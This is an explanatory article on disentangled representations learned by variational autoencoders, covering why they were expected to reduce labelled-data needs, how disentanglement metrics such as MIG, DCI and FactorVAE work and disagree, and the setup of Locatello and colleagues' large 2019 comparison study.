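# Disentangled representations and the number of labels a downstream task needs

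## What a disentangled representation is, and why it was expected to save labels

A disentangled representation is a learned code for data, usually a short list of numbers per image, in which each number carries information about at most one underlying property, such as an object's colour or size. During the 2010s, many machine-learning researchers expected that a classifier trained on such a code would need fewer labelled examples than one trained on a code that mixes the properties. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested this and other beliefs in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* by training more than 12,000 models without labels. They did not find that higher disentanglement scores reliably reduced the number of labelled examples needed.

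### One shape, five properties

A simple example is a set of small images, each showing one flat shape on a black background. The images differ only in the shape (heart, oval or square), its size, its colour (red, green or blue), its horizontal position and its vertical position. These five properties are the factors of variation, and their values are enough to redraw an image exactly. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image, however, holds 12,288 numbers, and moving the shape slightly to the right changes many of them, even though only one factor has changed.

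(The example is barely simplified from real research. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, generated 737,280 black-and-white images of exactly these three shapes, using 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Rotation stands where the example here has colour. Under the name dSprites the collection became a standard benchmark.)

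An encoder is a function, in practice a neural network, that turns an image's pixels into a short list of numbers, say ten. That list is the representation, and each number in it is one dimension. A downstream task is a prediction learned afterwards from those numbers instead of from the pixels, such as whether the shape in the image is a heart or whether it is large. The encoder can train on any number of images without labels, which are the correct answers for particular images. Only the downstream task needs them. Labelling usually takes human time, which is why people care about sample complexity, the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

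### Separated and mixed codes

Suppose only size and horizontal position vary, and each is written as −1 or 1. A separated code stores size in its first dimension and position in its second. A mixed code might store size plus position in the first and size minus position in the second.

| Image | Separated code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| small, on the left | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| large, on the left | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
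| small, on the right | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) |
| large, on the right | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

The mixed code loses no information, and the size can be recovered as half the sum of its two numbers. But neither number alone determines the size. If the first number is zero, the shape could be a large one on the left or a small one on the right. And if the shape grows while staying in place, both numbers change, whereas in the separated code only one does. Most of the field has this informal test in mind, and Locatello and colleagues describe the intuition as a change in one factor leading to a change in one dimension of the representation.

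With all five factors and ten dimensions, the mixing can be much worse than this, because a neural network can combine the factors in ways other than adding and subtracting them. A badly mixed code still contains the size, but recovering it may take a complicated function of all ten numbers.

### How a variational autoencoder learns a code

Most of the codes in this dispute come from variational autoencoders (VAEs), which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced. In an ordinary autoencoder, one network, the encoder, compresses an image into a few numbers, and a second network, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct the image from them. With so few numbers, the networks cannot simply copy the input. A VAE also adds noise to these numbers and pulls their distribution towards a fixed one.

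For each image, the encoder of a VAE returns two numbers per dimension, a mean and a spread. The training procedure draws a code by adding random noise to each mean, scaled by that dimension's spread. The decoder turns this noisy code back into an image. Training then adjusts both networks together to raise the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

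where $x$ is the image, $z$ the code, $q(z\mid x)$ the encoder's distribution over codes for that image, and $p(x\mid z)$ the probability that the decoder gives the image, starting from that code. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second is a penalty. It measures how far the encoder's distribution strays from $p(z)$, the prior, which is normally a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 in every dimension, each dimension independent of the rest. In effect the penalty puts a price on every dimension that carries information about the image, since to carry any it has to move its mean away from 0 or change its spread. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Kingma and Welling's original objective. Take away the noise and the penalty and what remains is the classical autoencoder, as *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) points out.

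The formula has no term for factors of variation, so its link to disentanglement is a hypothesis, which *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) developed by raising $\beta$ above 1. A higher $\beta$ penalises information more heavily, so the model has to describe the images compactly, and the prior favours descriptions whose dimensions are independent. If the images come from a few independent factors, giving each factor its own dimension might keep the penalty lowest. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) gives much the same intuition, that recovering the factors is the most efficient compression that still allows good reconstruction. But reconstructions tend to get blurrier as $\beta$ rises, and past a certain point the factors mix again because the code can no longer hold all of them.

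The idea worked fairly well on the dSprites images. With $\beta = 4$ and ten dimensions, Higgins and colleagues found one dimension for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for size and two for rotation, while the other five carried essentially no information. They listed no dimension for shape (heart, oval or square), and they called the result good but not perfect. With $\beta = 1$, in the 2017 paper, every dimension but one held at least two factors.

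After training, someone has to choose which numbers to give the downstream learner. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) lists the common options: a randomly drawn, noisy code, the single most likely code, or a description of the whole distribution. Disentanglement research usually uses the most likely code, which for a bell curve is the mean. The same image then always produces the same ten numbers, so a classifier with only a hundred labels doesn't also have to learn to handle random noise. However, most of the methods apply their penalties to the noisy codes, not to the means that the downstream learner receives. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of the noisy codes less correlated but those of the means more correlated. The exception was one method that penalises correlation in the means directly.

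### Where the expectation came from

An early version of the argument concerns faces. In a photograph of a face, the person's identity and expression both affect the pixels. For someone classifying expressions, identity is a nuisance that may well dominate the image. The traditional remedy was to hand-design features that ignore identity, but such features are useless for recognising people. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, proposed keeping identity and expression but separating them, so that one representation could serve either task.

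Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) turned this into a general programme in *Representation Learning*, the review that later papers cite for the promise of label savings. The review lists assumptions about the world that a learning method might exploit, two of which matter most here. One is that data come from multiple factors, and that what a learner finds out about one factor mostly carries over when the others change. In the running example, three colours, six sizes and 32 by 32 positions make 18,432 different ways to draw a heart. A learner that generalises only to images whose pixels closely match those it has seen may need labelled hearts from across that range, while one that represents shape separately from the other factors could, in principle, need only a handful.

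The other assumption is that different tasks draw on overlapping sets of factors, so separating them helps with more than one task. Because nobody can say in advance which factors a future task will need, Bengio and colleagues advised researchers to "disentangle as many factors as possible" and to discard as little information as is practical.

The review presents this idea as a hypothesis and does not measure any of it. Its closest statement about sample complexity is that modelling the relations among high-level concepts should take much less data than modelling raw inputs, but that is a different question from how many labels a classifier needs. It also cites two transfer-learning competitions from 2011 that representation-learning methods won. Those wins are decent evidence that learned representations help, but they don't show whether disentanglement contributed.

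Bengio (2013) made the argument explicit a year later in *Deep Learning of Representations*. He supposed that a simple function of the representation, such as a linear one, could predict each factor, ideally using only a few of the representation's elements. He wrote that this would "clearly" make a new supervised task much easier, because the learner could go straight to the relevant parts. This definition combines two properties: simple functions can predict the factors, and each function needs only a few dimensions. Either property might save labels without the other, and a good part of the later dispute is about which property saves labels.

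By 2013, Bengio also had experimental evidence that disentangling the input could help. He and Gulcehre had built an artificial image task on which every standard learner they tried failed, but a neural network could learn it when given a completely disentangled version of the input. Pre-training on the raw images without labels, however, did not separate the factors well enough for the networks to solve the task.

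The β-VAE papers seemed to close that gap, at least on simple images. Higgins and colleagues argued that with separated factors even a very simple linear classifier would be robust. Once it had learned a boundary that depends on shape, changes in size or colour would not affect its accuracy. Their experiments measured how well the model separated the factors and, in the 2016 paper, also how well it handled combinations of factors missing from its training data. Neither paper includes a plot of accuracy against the number of labels. Higgins and colleagues ended both papers by saying they believed that pre-training in this way would bring "significant improvements for scenarios such as transfer or fast learning".

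The belief persisted after the 2019 result. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) tests label savings as a practical benefit. On Shapes3D, a benchmark of rendered three-dimensional shapes, a classifier trained on the new method's representations with 100 labels reached 89.0% of its accuracy with 10,000 labels, compared with 86.3% for an earlier method, DyGA.

### The argument in four premises

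Put together from these sources, the expectation runs as follows.

1. The data come from a few factors of variation.
2. Training without labels can recover those factors in separate dimensions.
3. A score can tell when this has happened.
4. A learner that reads separated factors needs fewer labels than one that reads the same information mixed.

Without the third premise, nobody could check the other claims on a trained model or pick out the good models from a batch.

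The first has caused the least trouble, largely because the standard benchmarks satisfy it by construction. A graphics program, or a camera rig with known settings, produced their images from a list of factor values. Bengio acknowledged that the underlying factors of natural data are not obvious, and suggested that they might be whatever one can control separately.

Researchers have disputed the other three as well. Locatello and colleagues challenged the second by proving that no method can recover the factors from arbitrary unlabelled data without an inductive bias, which is something that makes it prefer one solution over others that fit equally well. The third is doubtful because researchers use several scores that do not always agree, and computing them requires the factor labels that unsupervised training is meant to avoid.

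The 2019 null result may not count against the fourth premise, although it seems to challenge it directly. If the trained models never separated the factors properly, or if the scores ranked the models badly, the experiment provides little evidence about what a learner could do with factors that really are separate. Locatello and colleagues made a version of this point, warning that models trained with some supervision might give different results.

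The fourth premise is also ambiguous about which kind of learner it covers. In the small table above, a linear classifier can recover the size from the mixed code by adding two numbers, so the mixing makes little difference to it. A decision tree splits on one dimension at a time, so it needs two splits on the mixed code but only one on the separated code. With ten dimensions and a hundred labels, that gap could grow, or it could turn out not to matter much.

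## How disentanglement is measured

To test on trained models whether disentanglement reduces the number of labels a downstream task needs, researchers need to score how disentangled each model's representation is. They have proposed at least a dozen scores, which can rank the same models quite differently. This is partly because the scores measure different properties, all called disentanglement, and partly because they estimate the same property in different ways.

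### Three properties under one name

In 2018 Eastwood and Williams, and independently Ridgeway and Mozer, split the informal idea into three properties. Disentanglement, in the narrow sense, is the one already defined, at most one factor per dimension. Completeness means that a single dimension carries each factor. Informativeness is how well a simple model can predict the factors from the whole code. (Ridgeway and Mozer's names for the three were modularity, compactness and explicitness, and many papers use those instead.)

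A code can have one property and lack another. For example, a set of images might show a shape in 6 sizes, numbered 0 to 5, and 32 horizontal positions. A code that stores the size twice, in dimensions 1 and 2, and the position in dimension 3 is disentangled but not complete. A code that combines both into one whole number, 6 × position + size, is complete but not disentangled. It loses no information, because dividing by 6 gives the position and leaves the size as the remainder, but a linear model could hardly recover the size from it. A code that stores only the size is perfectly disentangled but useless for finding the position.

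Completeness is the property people disagree about. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020), a review of the scores, gives the example of a rotation angle. If one number between 0 and 2π stores the angle, a shape turned by just over zero and a shape turned by just under a full circle look almost the same but get codes at opposite ends of the range. Storing the angle's sine and cosine removes the jump but takes two dimensions. The β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on dSprites used two dimensions for rotation, which a completeness score would penalize. Something like a facial expression probably doesn't fit in one number.

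Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, mostly defend the stricter notion, in which each factor has one dimension. If a factor may occupy any set of dimensions, finding it requires searching through the sets, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the code. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, prioritize disentanglement over completeness. They point out that a code with more active dimensions than factors cannot be perfect on both, since either at least two dimensions must share a factor or one dimension must mix several.

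*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins et al., 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of transformations, such as sliding a shape sideways or turning it. These transformations form a group, which means roughly that one can chain them and undo them. The group splits into subgroups that act independently, one for sliding and one for turning. A code is disentangled relative to that split if it meets two conditions. First, transforming the scene and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then applying a matching transformation to the code, a property called equivariance. Second, the code must divide into parts such that each subgroup changes only its own part. A part may have several dimensions, so sine and cosine together are a valid code for rotation. The definition doesn't supply a score, and a factor such as whether the shape is a heart, oval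 or square has no equally obvious group of transformations.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, compared definitions built on ordinary functions, equivariant maps, relations and random maps. They found that the definitions share a core idea, a product of separate parts, but differ in crucial ways, and they present the choice of definition as depending on context.

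### Scores that hold one factor still

The BetaVAE score, introduced with the β-VAE, requires control over which images are drawn. An evaluator picks a factor at random, such as object size, and draws two batches of 64 images in which the size is the same throughout and everything else varies freely. The evaluator then encodes the images, pairs them across the batches, and averages the absolute difference in each dimension over the 64 pairs. A dimension that encodes only size has an average difference of zero. The averages form one training example for a linear classifier that predicts which factor was fixed. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained the classifier on 10,000 such examples and used its accuracy on 5,000 new ones as the score.

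The classifier can succeed even when the code is not disentangled. If one factor has no dimension of its own, the classifier can still identify it by elimination when the dimensions of all the other factors vary. It can also combine dimensions. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code in which every dimension was an equal blend of two factors, and it got a perfect BetaVAE score.

Kim and Mnih proposed the FactorVAE score in 2018. For each batch of 64 images, it holds one factor fixed, divides each dimension's variance in the batch by its variance over the whole data set, and records only which dimension varied least. A majority vote then links each dimension to the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension varied least. The score is how often those links identify the fixed factor correctly. This prevents the classifier from identifying a factor by ruling out the others, but codes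 that blend factors can still score high.

Neither score falls if a code stores a factor twice, so both measure disentanglement rather than completeness. The interventional robustness score (IRS), also from 2018 or shortly after, reverses the procedure. It keeps the factor of interest fixed, changes the others, and records the largest shift in the dimension that is supposed to hold the fixed factor.

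### Scores built from a matrix

Most other scores need only a sample of images with known factor values, and nobody has to hold any factor fixed. Locatello and colleagues describe computing these scores in two steps. The first fills in a matrix with one row per factor and one column per dimension, where each entry is how strongly that dimension relates to that factor. The second applies an aggregation rule that reduces the matrix to one number.

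A common entry is the mutual information $I(v_i; z_j)$, the amount by which knowing dimension $z_j$ reduces the uncertainty about factor $v_i$. Dividing it by the factor's entropy $H(v_i)$, which is the uncertainty before $z_j$ is known, gives a share between 0, where the dimension gives no information about the factor, and 1, where it determines the factor's value. In the earlier example with two sizes and two positions, each factor in the separated code has a share of 1 in its own dimension and 0 in the other. In the mixed code, which stores size plus position and size minus position, all four shares are 0.5, because each number determines both size and position half of the time and otherwise leaves the two values of each equally likely.

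The mutual information gap (MIG) goes through the matrix factor by factor. With $K$ factors, and $j_i$ the dimension that is most informative about factor $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{I(v_i;z_{j_i})-\max_{j\neq j_i} I(v_i;z_j)}{H(v_i)}.$$

So it takes each factor's best dimension, subtracts the runner-up, and averages. The separated code gets 1 and the mixed code 0.

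DCI disentanglement, from Eastwood and Williams, goes through the matrix dimension by dimension. (DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.) Its entries $R_{ij}$ are importances. A model such as gradient boosted trees learns to predict factor $i$ from the whole code, and $R_{ij}$ is how much it relies on dimension $j$. The rule turns each column into proportions and measures how concentrated they are:

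$$p_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_{kj}},\qquad D_j = 1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij},\qquad D=\sum_j \rho_j D_j .$$

$D_j$ is 1 if dimension $j$ matters for one factor only, and 0 if it matters equally for all. The weight $\rho_j$ is that dimension's share of the total importance in the matrix, so a nearly unused dimension contributes little to the score. DCI completeness applies the same calculation to the rows, with proportions over the $d$ dimensions, a logarithm of base $d$, and an unweighted average over factors. DCI informativeness comes from the model's prediction error.

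The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) applies MIG's gap rule to a different matrix, in which $S_{ij}$ is how well a linear model predicts factor $i$ from dimension $j$ alone. It is the average over factors of the highest $S_{ij}$ minus the second highest. Modularity, the score by Ridgeway and Mozer, uses mutual information like MIG but works by dimension. If $i^*$ is the factor that dimension $j$ is most informative about, the dimension scores

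$$1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq i^*} I(v_i;z_j)^2}{(K-1)\,I(v_{i^*};z_j)^2},$$

and Modularity is the average over dimensions.

| Score | Entry in the matrix | Aggregation rule | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | mutual information | gap between a factor's two best dimensions | mainly completeness |
| SAP | accuracy from one dimension | gap between a factor's two best dimensions | mainly completeness |
| DCI disentanglement | importance to a predictor | concentration of each dimension on one factor | disentanglement |
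| Modularity | mutual information | squared leakage to other factors, per dimension | disentanglement |

### Two codes with the same MIG

The difference between the rules is easiest to see on two small codes. The two factors have equal entropy, and each entry is a share of a factor's entropy. Code A is a perfect code, included for reference, with each factor entirely in its own dimension.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
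|---|---|---|---|
| Code B, factor 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Code B, factor 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Code C, factor 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Code C, factor 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

In code B, the two best dimensions for factor 1 tie, so factor 1 has a gap of 0. Factor 2 has a gap of 0.9, and MIG is the average, 0.45. In code C, both factors have a gap of 0.45, so MIG is again 0.45.

With the same matrices, code B has a DCI disentanglement score of 1 because each of its dimensions relates to only one factor. Code C scores $1+\log_2 0.5 = 0$ because its only active dimension is split evenly between the two factors. Code C has the higher completeness score, at 1 compared with 0.68 for code B.

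MIG drops in code B because two dimensions share a factor, and in code C because the only useful dimension holds less than half of the information about either factor. It does not measure the mixing of factors in code C. Someone who picked models by MIG would be indifferent between code B, which has no mixing, and code C, whose only useful dimension mixes both factors.

The rotation angle has the same effect in practice. Carbonneau and colleagues scored different ways of encoding four independent angles, with these results (the DCI scores use a random forest, another tree-based predictor).

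| How the code stores each angle | FactorVAE | DCI disentanglement | Modularity | DCI completeness | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sine and cosine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| the angle, twice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| the angle, four times | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A MIG of 0 is hard to defend as a measure of disentanglement for a code that separates the angles perfectly. The SAP score of 0.6 is higher, but somewhat by accident. A straight line can predict about 60% of the variation in an angle from its sine and almost none from its cosine, so the two dimensions score differently even though they are equally informative about the angle.

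### How far the scores agree on trained models

Locatello and colleagues compared seven disentanglement scores on the VAEs in their enlarged study. On dSprites and two of its variants, the scores correlated strongly, except for Modularity and, to some extent, IRS. On the other data sets, the correlations were mild.

The study also includes two models trained on Shapes3D. To inspect a model by eye, researchers change one dimension at a time and decode the result, which ideally alters only one property of the picture. By this test the two models look about equally disentangled. The second may be slightly better, since in the first the object's shape changes a little along a dimension that mainly controls something else. Yet the first model has the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), while the second has the higher DCI disentanglement score (0.94 versus 0.77).

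To find the source of these differences, Locatello and colleagues combined every matrix with every aggregation rule. When they held the matrix fixed, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness always agreed closely, while DCI disentanglement agreed less with MIG and SAP, which fits the split between completeness and disentanglement. But changing the matrix under a fixed rule also reordered the models, and the factors that a given model appeared to mix could depend on the matrix. One Shapes3D model appeared to mix object colour and size according to the tree importances, but viewing angle and wall colour according to mutual information.

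Modularity was the outlier, and its correlation with the other scores varied dramatically with the matrix. It tends to be too high, and Carbonneau and colleagues suggest this is because it divides by the largest entry. Squaring the entries makes this worse. For example, if there are five factors and one dimension carries 0.5 of the first and 0.25 of each of the other four, Modularity gives that dimension 0.75, while the DCI rule gives it 0.03. Both scores are calculated correctly, but if most trained models get a high Modularity, small estimation errors can decide their order.

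The disagreement matters when someone uses a score to choose a model. Locatello and colleagues used one score to choose training settings, then compared them with randomly chosen settings on the same data set with a new random seed. The chosen settings did at least as well in 81.9% of trials when judged by the same score, but in 62.1% when judged by a different score picked at random. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on each of two data sets and found that the rankings by different scores were often weakly, and sometimes negatively, correlated.

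The advice in the 2020 study is to use the DCI aggregation rule with either tree importances or mutual information as the matrix, and ideally to compute it with each. That seems right for checking whether dimensions mix factors, but it is incomplete because any flaw in the matrix also affects the score.

### Later corrections

One problem that Mahon and colleagues correct is that the usual scores look for each factor's best dimension separately, so the same dimension can end up representing several factors. For example, in a dataset of blue and yellow squares and circles, a dimension might be 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random for the rest. It predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. If the second dimension is noise, the first represents both factors. If the second dimension then improves until it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the code is closer to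 separating the factors, yet MIG, SAP and DCI all go down. Mahon and colleagues instead match all the factors at once, so that no two share a dimension.

The other problem is that a matrix that scores each dimension separately misses information that exists only in combinations of dimensions. Suppose dimensions 1 and 2 are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an image shows a heart exactly when they differ. Each dimension alone has zero mutual information with whether the image shows a heart, but the two together determine it.

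Their two replacement scores follow from these points. Single-neuron classification measures how accurately a factor's matched dimension alone predicts the factor, rescaled so that chance gives 0. Neuron knockout uses two small neural networks trained to predict the factor, one from the whole code and one from the code without the matched dimension. The score is the drop in accuracy between them. A big drop means that the rest of the code doesn't contain the factor, even when its dimensions are combined. Both scores assume the strict notion of one dimension per factor, so a code that represents rotation by its sine and cosine would score lower on each.

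*DCI-ES* (2022), by Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, adds a measure of how hard a code is to use. Two codes may contain the same information while one needs a much more powerful predictor to extract it. The explicitness score (the E) tracks how prediction error falls as the predictor's capacity grows, and is high if a low-capacity predictor already does well. The paper also adds a score for the code's size (the S). If a code consists of the factor labels after a linear mixing, disentanglement can be 0 and explicitness still 1. The mixed code of sizes and positions is a small example of this. Explicitness may well be the most important addition for the question of how many labels a task needs, because a high DCI disentanglement score alone doesn't measure how easily a given learner can use the code.

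Hsu and colleagues had more practical complaints. The gap rules ignore everything below the second-largest entry. Mutual information on continuous codes usually involves sorting the values into bins, and the result depends heavily on the bins. Tree-based importances depend on settings such as the depth of the trees, which some studies never tuned. Their replacement, InfoMEC, consists of three scores. With $N_{ij}=I(v_i;z_j)/H(v_i)$ for the shares and $d$ now counting only the active dimensions, the one for disentanglement is

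$$\mathrm{InfoM}=\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\max_i N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}-\frac{1}{K}\right)\Big/\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

It asks what fraction of a dimension's total belongs to its main factor, and rescales so that an even spread gives 0. The dimension with shares of 0.5 and four times 0.25, to which Modularity gave 0.75, gets 0.17. InfoC, for completeness, applies the same formula to the rows, with the roles of factors and dimensions exchanged. InfoE, for informativeness, is the average over factors of how much of a linear model's prediction loss disappears once it may use the code:

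$$\mathrm{InfoE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{H_{\mathrm{lin}}(v_i)-H_{\mathrm{lin}}(v_i\mid z)}{H_{\mathrm{lin}}(v_i)},$$

where $H_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the lowest loss that a linear model can reach, without the code or with it. For continuous codes, a nearest-neighbour method replaces the bins.

Across the models that Hsu and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between the new scores and their DCI counterparts was 0.80 for disentanglement, 0.77 for informativeness and 0.59 for completeness. The two sets of scores therefore mostly rank models in the same order, but their values can differ widely. For example, a plain autoencoder averaged 0.40 on InfoM over four data sets, and 0.12 on DCI disentanglement.

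### When the factors depend on each other

The examples so far had independent factors, but real factors are often correlated, which makes disentanglement difficult even to define. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) uses the example of fruit. If a dimension encodes that the fruit is a banana, it also indicates that the fruit is probably yellow. A code that fully captures the shape must therefore carry some information about the colour.

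Dependence between factors can give even a perfect code a low score. Suppose shape and colour each have two equally likely values and match in 90% of images. A perfect code, with shape in dimension 1 and colour in dimension 2, then has shares of 1 on the diagonal of its matrix and 0.53 off it. Its MIG is 0.47, and the DCI disentanglement rule applied to the same matrix gives 0.07. Tree importances mostly avoid the problem here, because trees that can use both dimensions will split on the one that determines the factor. In constructed tests by Almudévar and Ortega, DCI disentanglement was indeed largely insensitive to the dependence, while FactorVAE, MIG, SAP and Modularity could not reach their maximum when the dependence was strongest.

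Almudévar and Ortega propose to ask whether a dimension tells anything about the image beyond its own factor. If you already know that the fruit is a banana, the shape dimension should add nothing about its colour. They measure this with two ratios,

$$m_{ij}=\frac{I(z_j;v_i)}{I(z_j;x)},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{I(v_i;z_j)}{I(v_i;x)},$$

where $x$ is the image. Minimality, $m_{ij}$, is the fraction of a dimension's information that concerns factor $i$. Sufficiency, $s_{ij}$, is the fraction of what the image reveals about factor $i$ that the dimension retains. The overall scores average the best minimality for each dimension and the best sufficiency for each factor. The perfect fruit code gets 1 on both. One has to report the two together, because a single dimension that packs in every factor would also have a sufficiency of 1. Minimality also falls when a dimension picks up irrelevant detail such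 as shadows, which the older scores in their tests did not register.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) changes the definition of disentanglement. It characterises factors by how they act on the observed data rather than by how often their values occur together, so the definition doesn't depend on correlations between the factors.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the common scores on artificial codes whose structure they knew exactly, and no score was reliable in every setting. When one factor was a function of another, DCI disentanglement fell below 1 even for a perfect code, especially with few factors. Extra dimensions inflated the score, which makes it hard to compare models with codes of different lengths. For codes that mixed all the factors linearly, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80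 with ten. The paper is not quite consistent about lost factors. According to its summary, DCI disentanglement stays perfect when a code drops nine of ten factors, but its detailed experiment describes a steady decline. In any case, disentanglement by definition does not measure whether factors are missing, so it needs to be reported alongside informativeness.

Evaluation practice has only partly adapted to correlated factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) still relies on the FactorVAE and DCI scores for models trained on Shapes3D with correlated factors. With three correlated pairs, DCI fell from 0.837 to 0.801, and it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the model and how much from the score. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by training on correlated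 data and computing its scores on uncorrelated test sets. This is sensible, but it requires enough labelled images of rare combinations, such as red bananas.

### What the labels cost

Every score described here requires the true factor values, and BetaVAE and FactorVAE also require a way to draw images with one factor held fixed. Benchmarks provide both, but they are hard to get elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues found that the scores ranked models consistently across two runs with 10,000 labelled examples, and much less consistently with 100. FactorVAE and IRS needed the fewest examples, followed by DCI disentanglement and MIG.

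Someone training a classifier with 100 labels cannot label 10,000 examples with every factor just to choose an encoder. Many natural data sets have no agreed list of factors, and *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict formulation of disentanglement often applies only to toy data sets. Disentanglement scores are therefore mainly useful for research on benchmarks. With a few hundred labels and a particular task, it is probably better to train a classifier on each of several candidate codes and compare their accuracy on held-out examples.

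## The 2019 experiment and its result

Locatello and colleagues compared the leading unsupervised methods under the same conditions, then checked whether models with higher disentanglement scores needed fewer labels for downstream tasks. They implemented all the methods and scores from scratch and used the same network architecture for every model. Only the training objective, the strength of its penalty, the data set and the random seed varied.

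### Six training objectives

All six methods build on the penalty of the ordinary VAE, which pulls each image's code towards the prior. Averaged over the images, that penalty is a sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the information that the noisy code carries about the image, and $q(z)$ is the distribution of noisy codes over the whole data set. The last term measures how far this distribution is from the prior, whose dimensions are independent. The β-VAE multiplies the whole sum by $\beta$, which pushes the dimensions towards independence but also makes the code less informative.

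Kim and Mnih argued that disentanglement does not require giving up information. Their FactorVAE (the method, not the score of the same name) keeps the ordinary penalty and adds a separate one on the total correlation,

$$\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

which is zero only if the dimensions are independent of each other. Computing it exactly is impractical, so FactorVAE trains a second network to tell real codes from shuffled ones, which combine dimensions from different images. The better that network does, the higher the estimated total correlation. The β-TCVAE, by Chen and colleagues, penalises the same quantity but estimates it with a formula from each batch of images.

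Kumar and colleagues' two DIP-VAE methods penalise something simpler, the covariance matrix $C$ of the codes:

$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2+\lambda_d\sum_i (C_{ii}-1)^2 .$$

The first sum penalises dimensions that vary together, and the second keeps each dimension's variance near 1. $C$ is the covariance of the encoder's means in DIP-VAE-I and of the noisy codes in DIP-VAE-II.

The AnnealedVAE of Burgess and colleagues replaces the ordinary penalty with $\gamma\,|D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))-C|$. The target value $C$ for the KL divergence rises from zero during training. While the target is low, the code can hold very little, and the hope is that the model uses this capacity for the factor that improves the reconstruction most. As the target rises, the model can add the other factors one at a time.

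| Method | Change to the VAE objective | Strengths in the study |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | multiplies the whole penalty | β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | holds the penalty near a rising target | final C = 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | adds total correlation, estimated by a second network | γ = 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | adds total correlation, estimated from each batch | β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
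| DIP-VAE-I | adds covariance of the means | λ_od = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| DIP-VAE-II | adds covariance of the noisy codes | λ_od = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

The β-VAE with β = 1 is the ordinary VAE, so the study includes a baseline without any extra pressure towards disentanglement.

### The training runs

For each method and strength, Locatello and colleagues trained 50 models per data set, each with a different random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the other random choices during training. Six methods, six strengths, 50 seeds and seven data sets make 12,600 models. They estimated that repeating the work would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor of the time. They fixed the strengths in advance because adding new ones after seeing the results would have favoured whichever methods they tuned more.

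Every model had ten latent dimensions and used the same convolutional encoder and decoder, with the same optimiser. Each trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 64 images.

Four of the data sets were already standard: dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D (rendered cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). The other three are harder versions of dSprites that Locatello and colleagues made for the study. Color-dSprites gives the shape a random colour, Noisy-dSprites fills the background with random noise, and Scream-dSprites puts the shape on a random patch of Munch's *The Scream*. The scores and the downstream tasks don't involve these additions, so an ideal encoder would leave them out of its representation.

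Before scoring the models, they looked at some reconstructions. Most were blurry but recognisable, though the models lost the shape altogether on Scream-dSprites. A classifier given such a code can hardly distinguish a heart from a square, however well the code separates position and size.

They then computed six scores for each model: BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, DCI disentanglement, Modularity and SAP. In a short commentary on the study, they reported a total of more than 150,000 scores.

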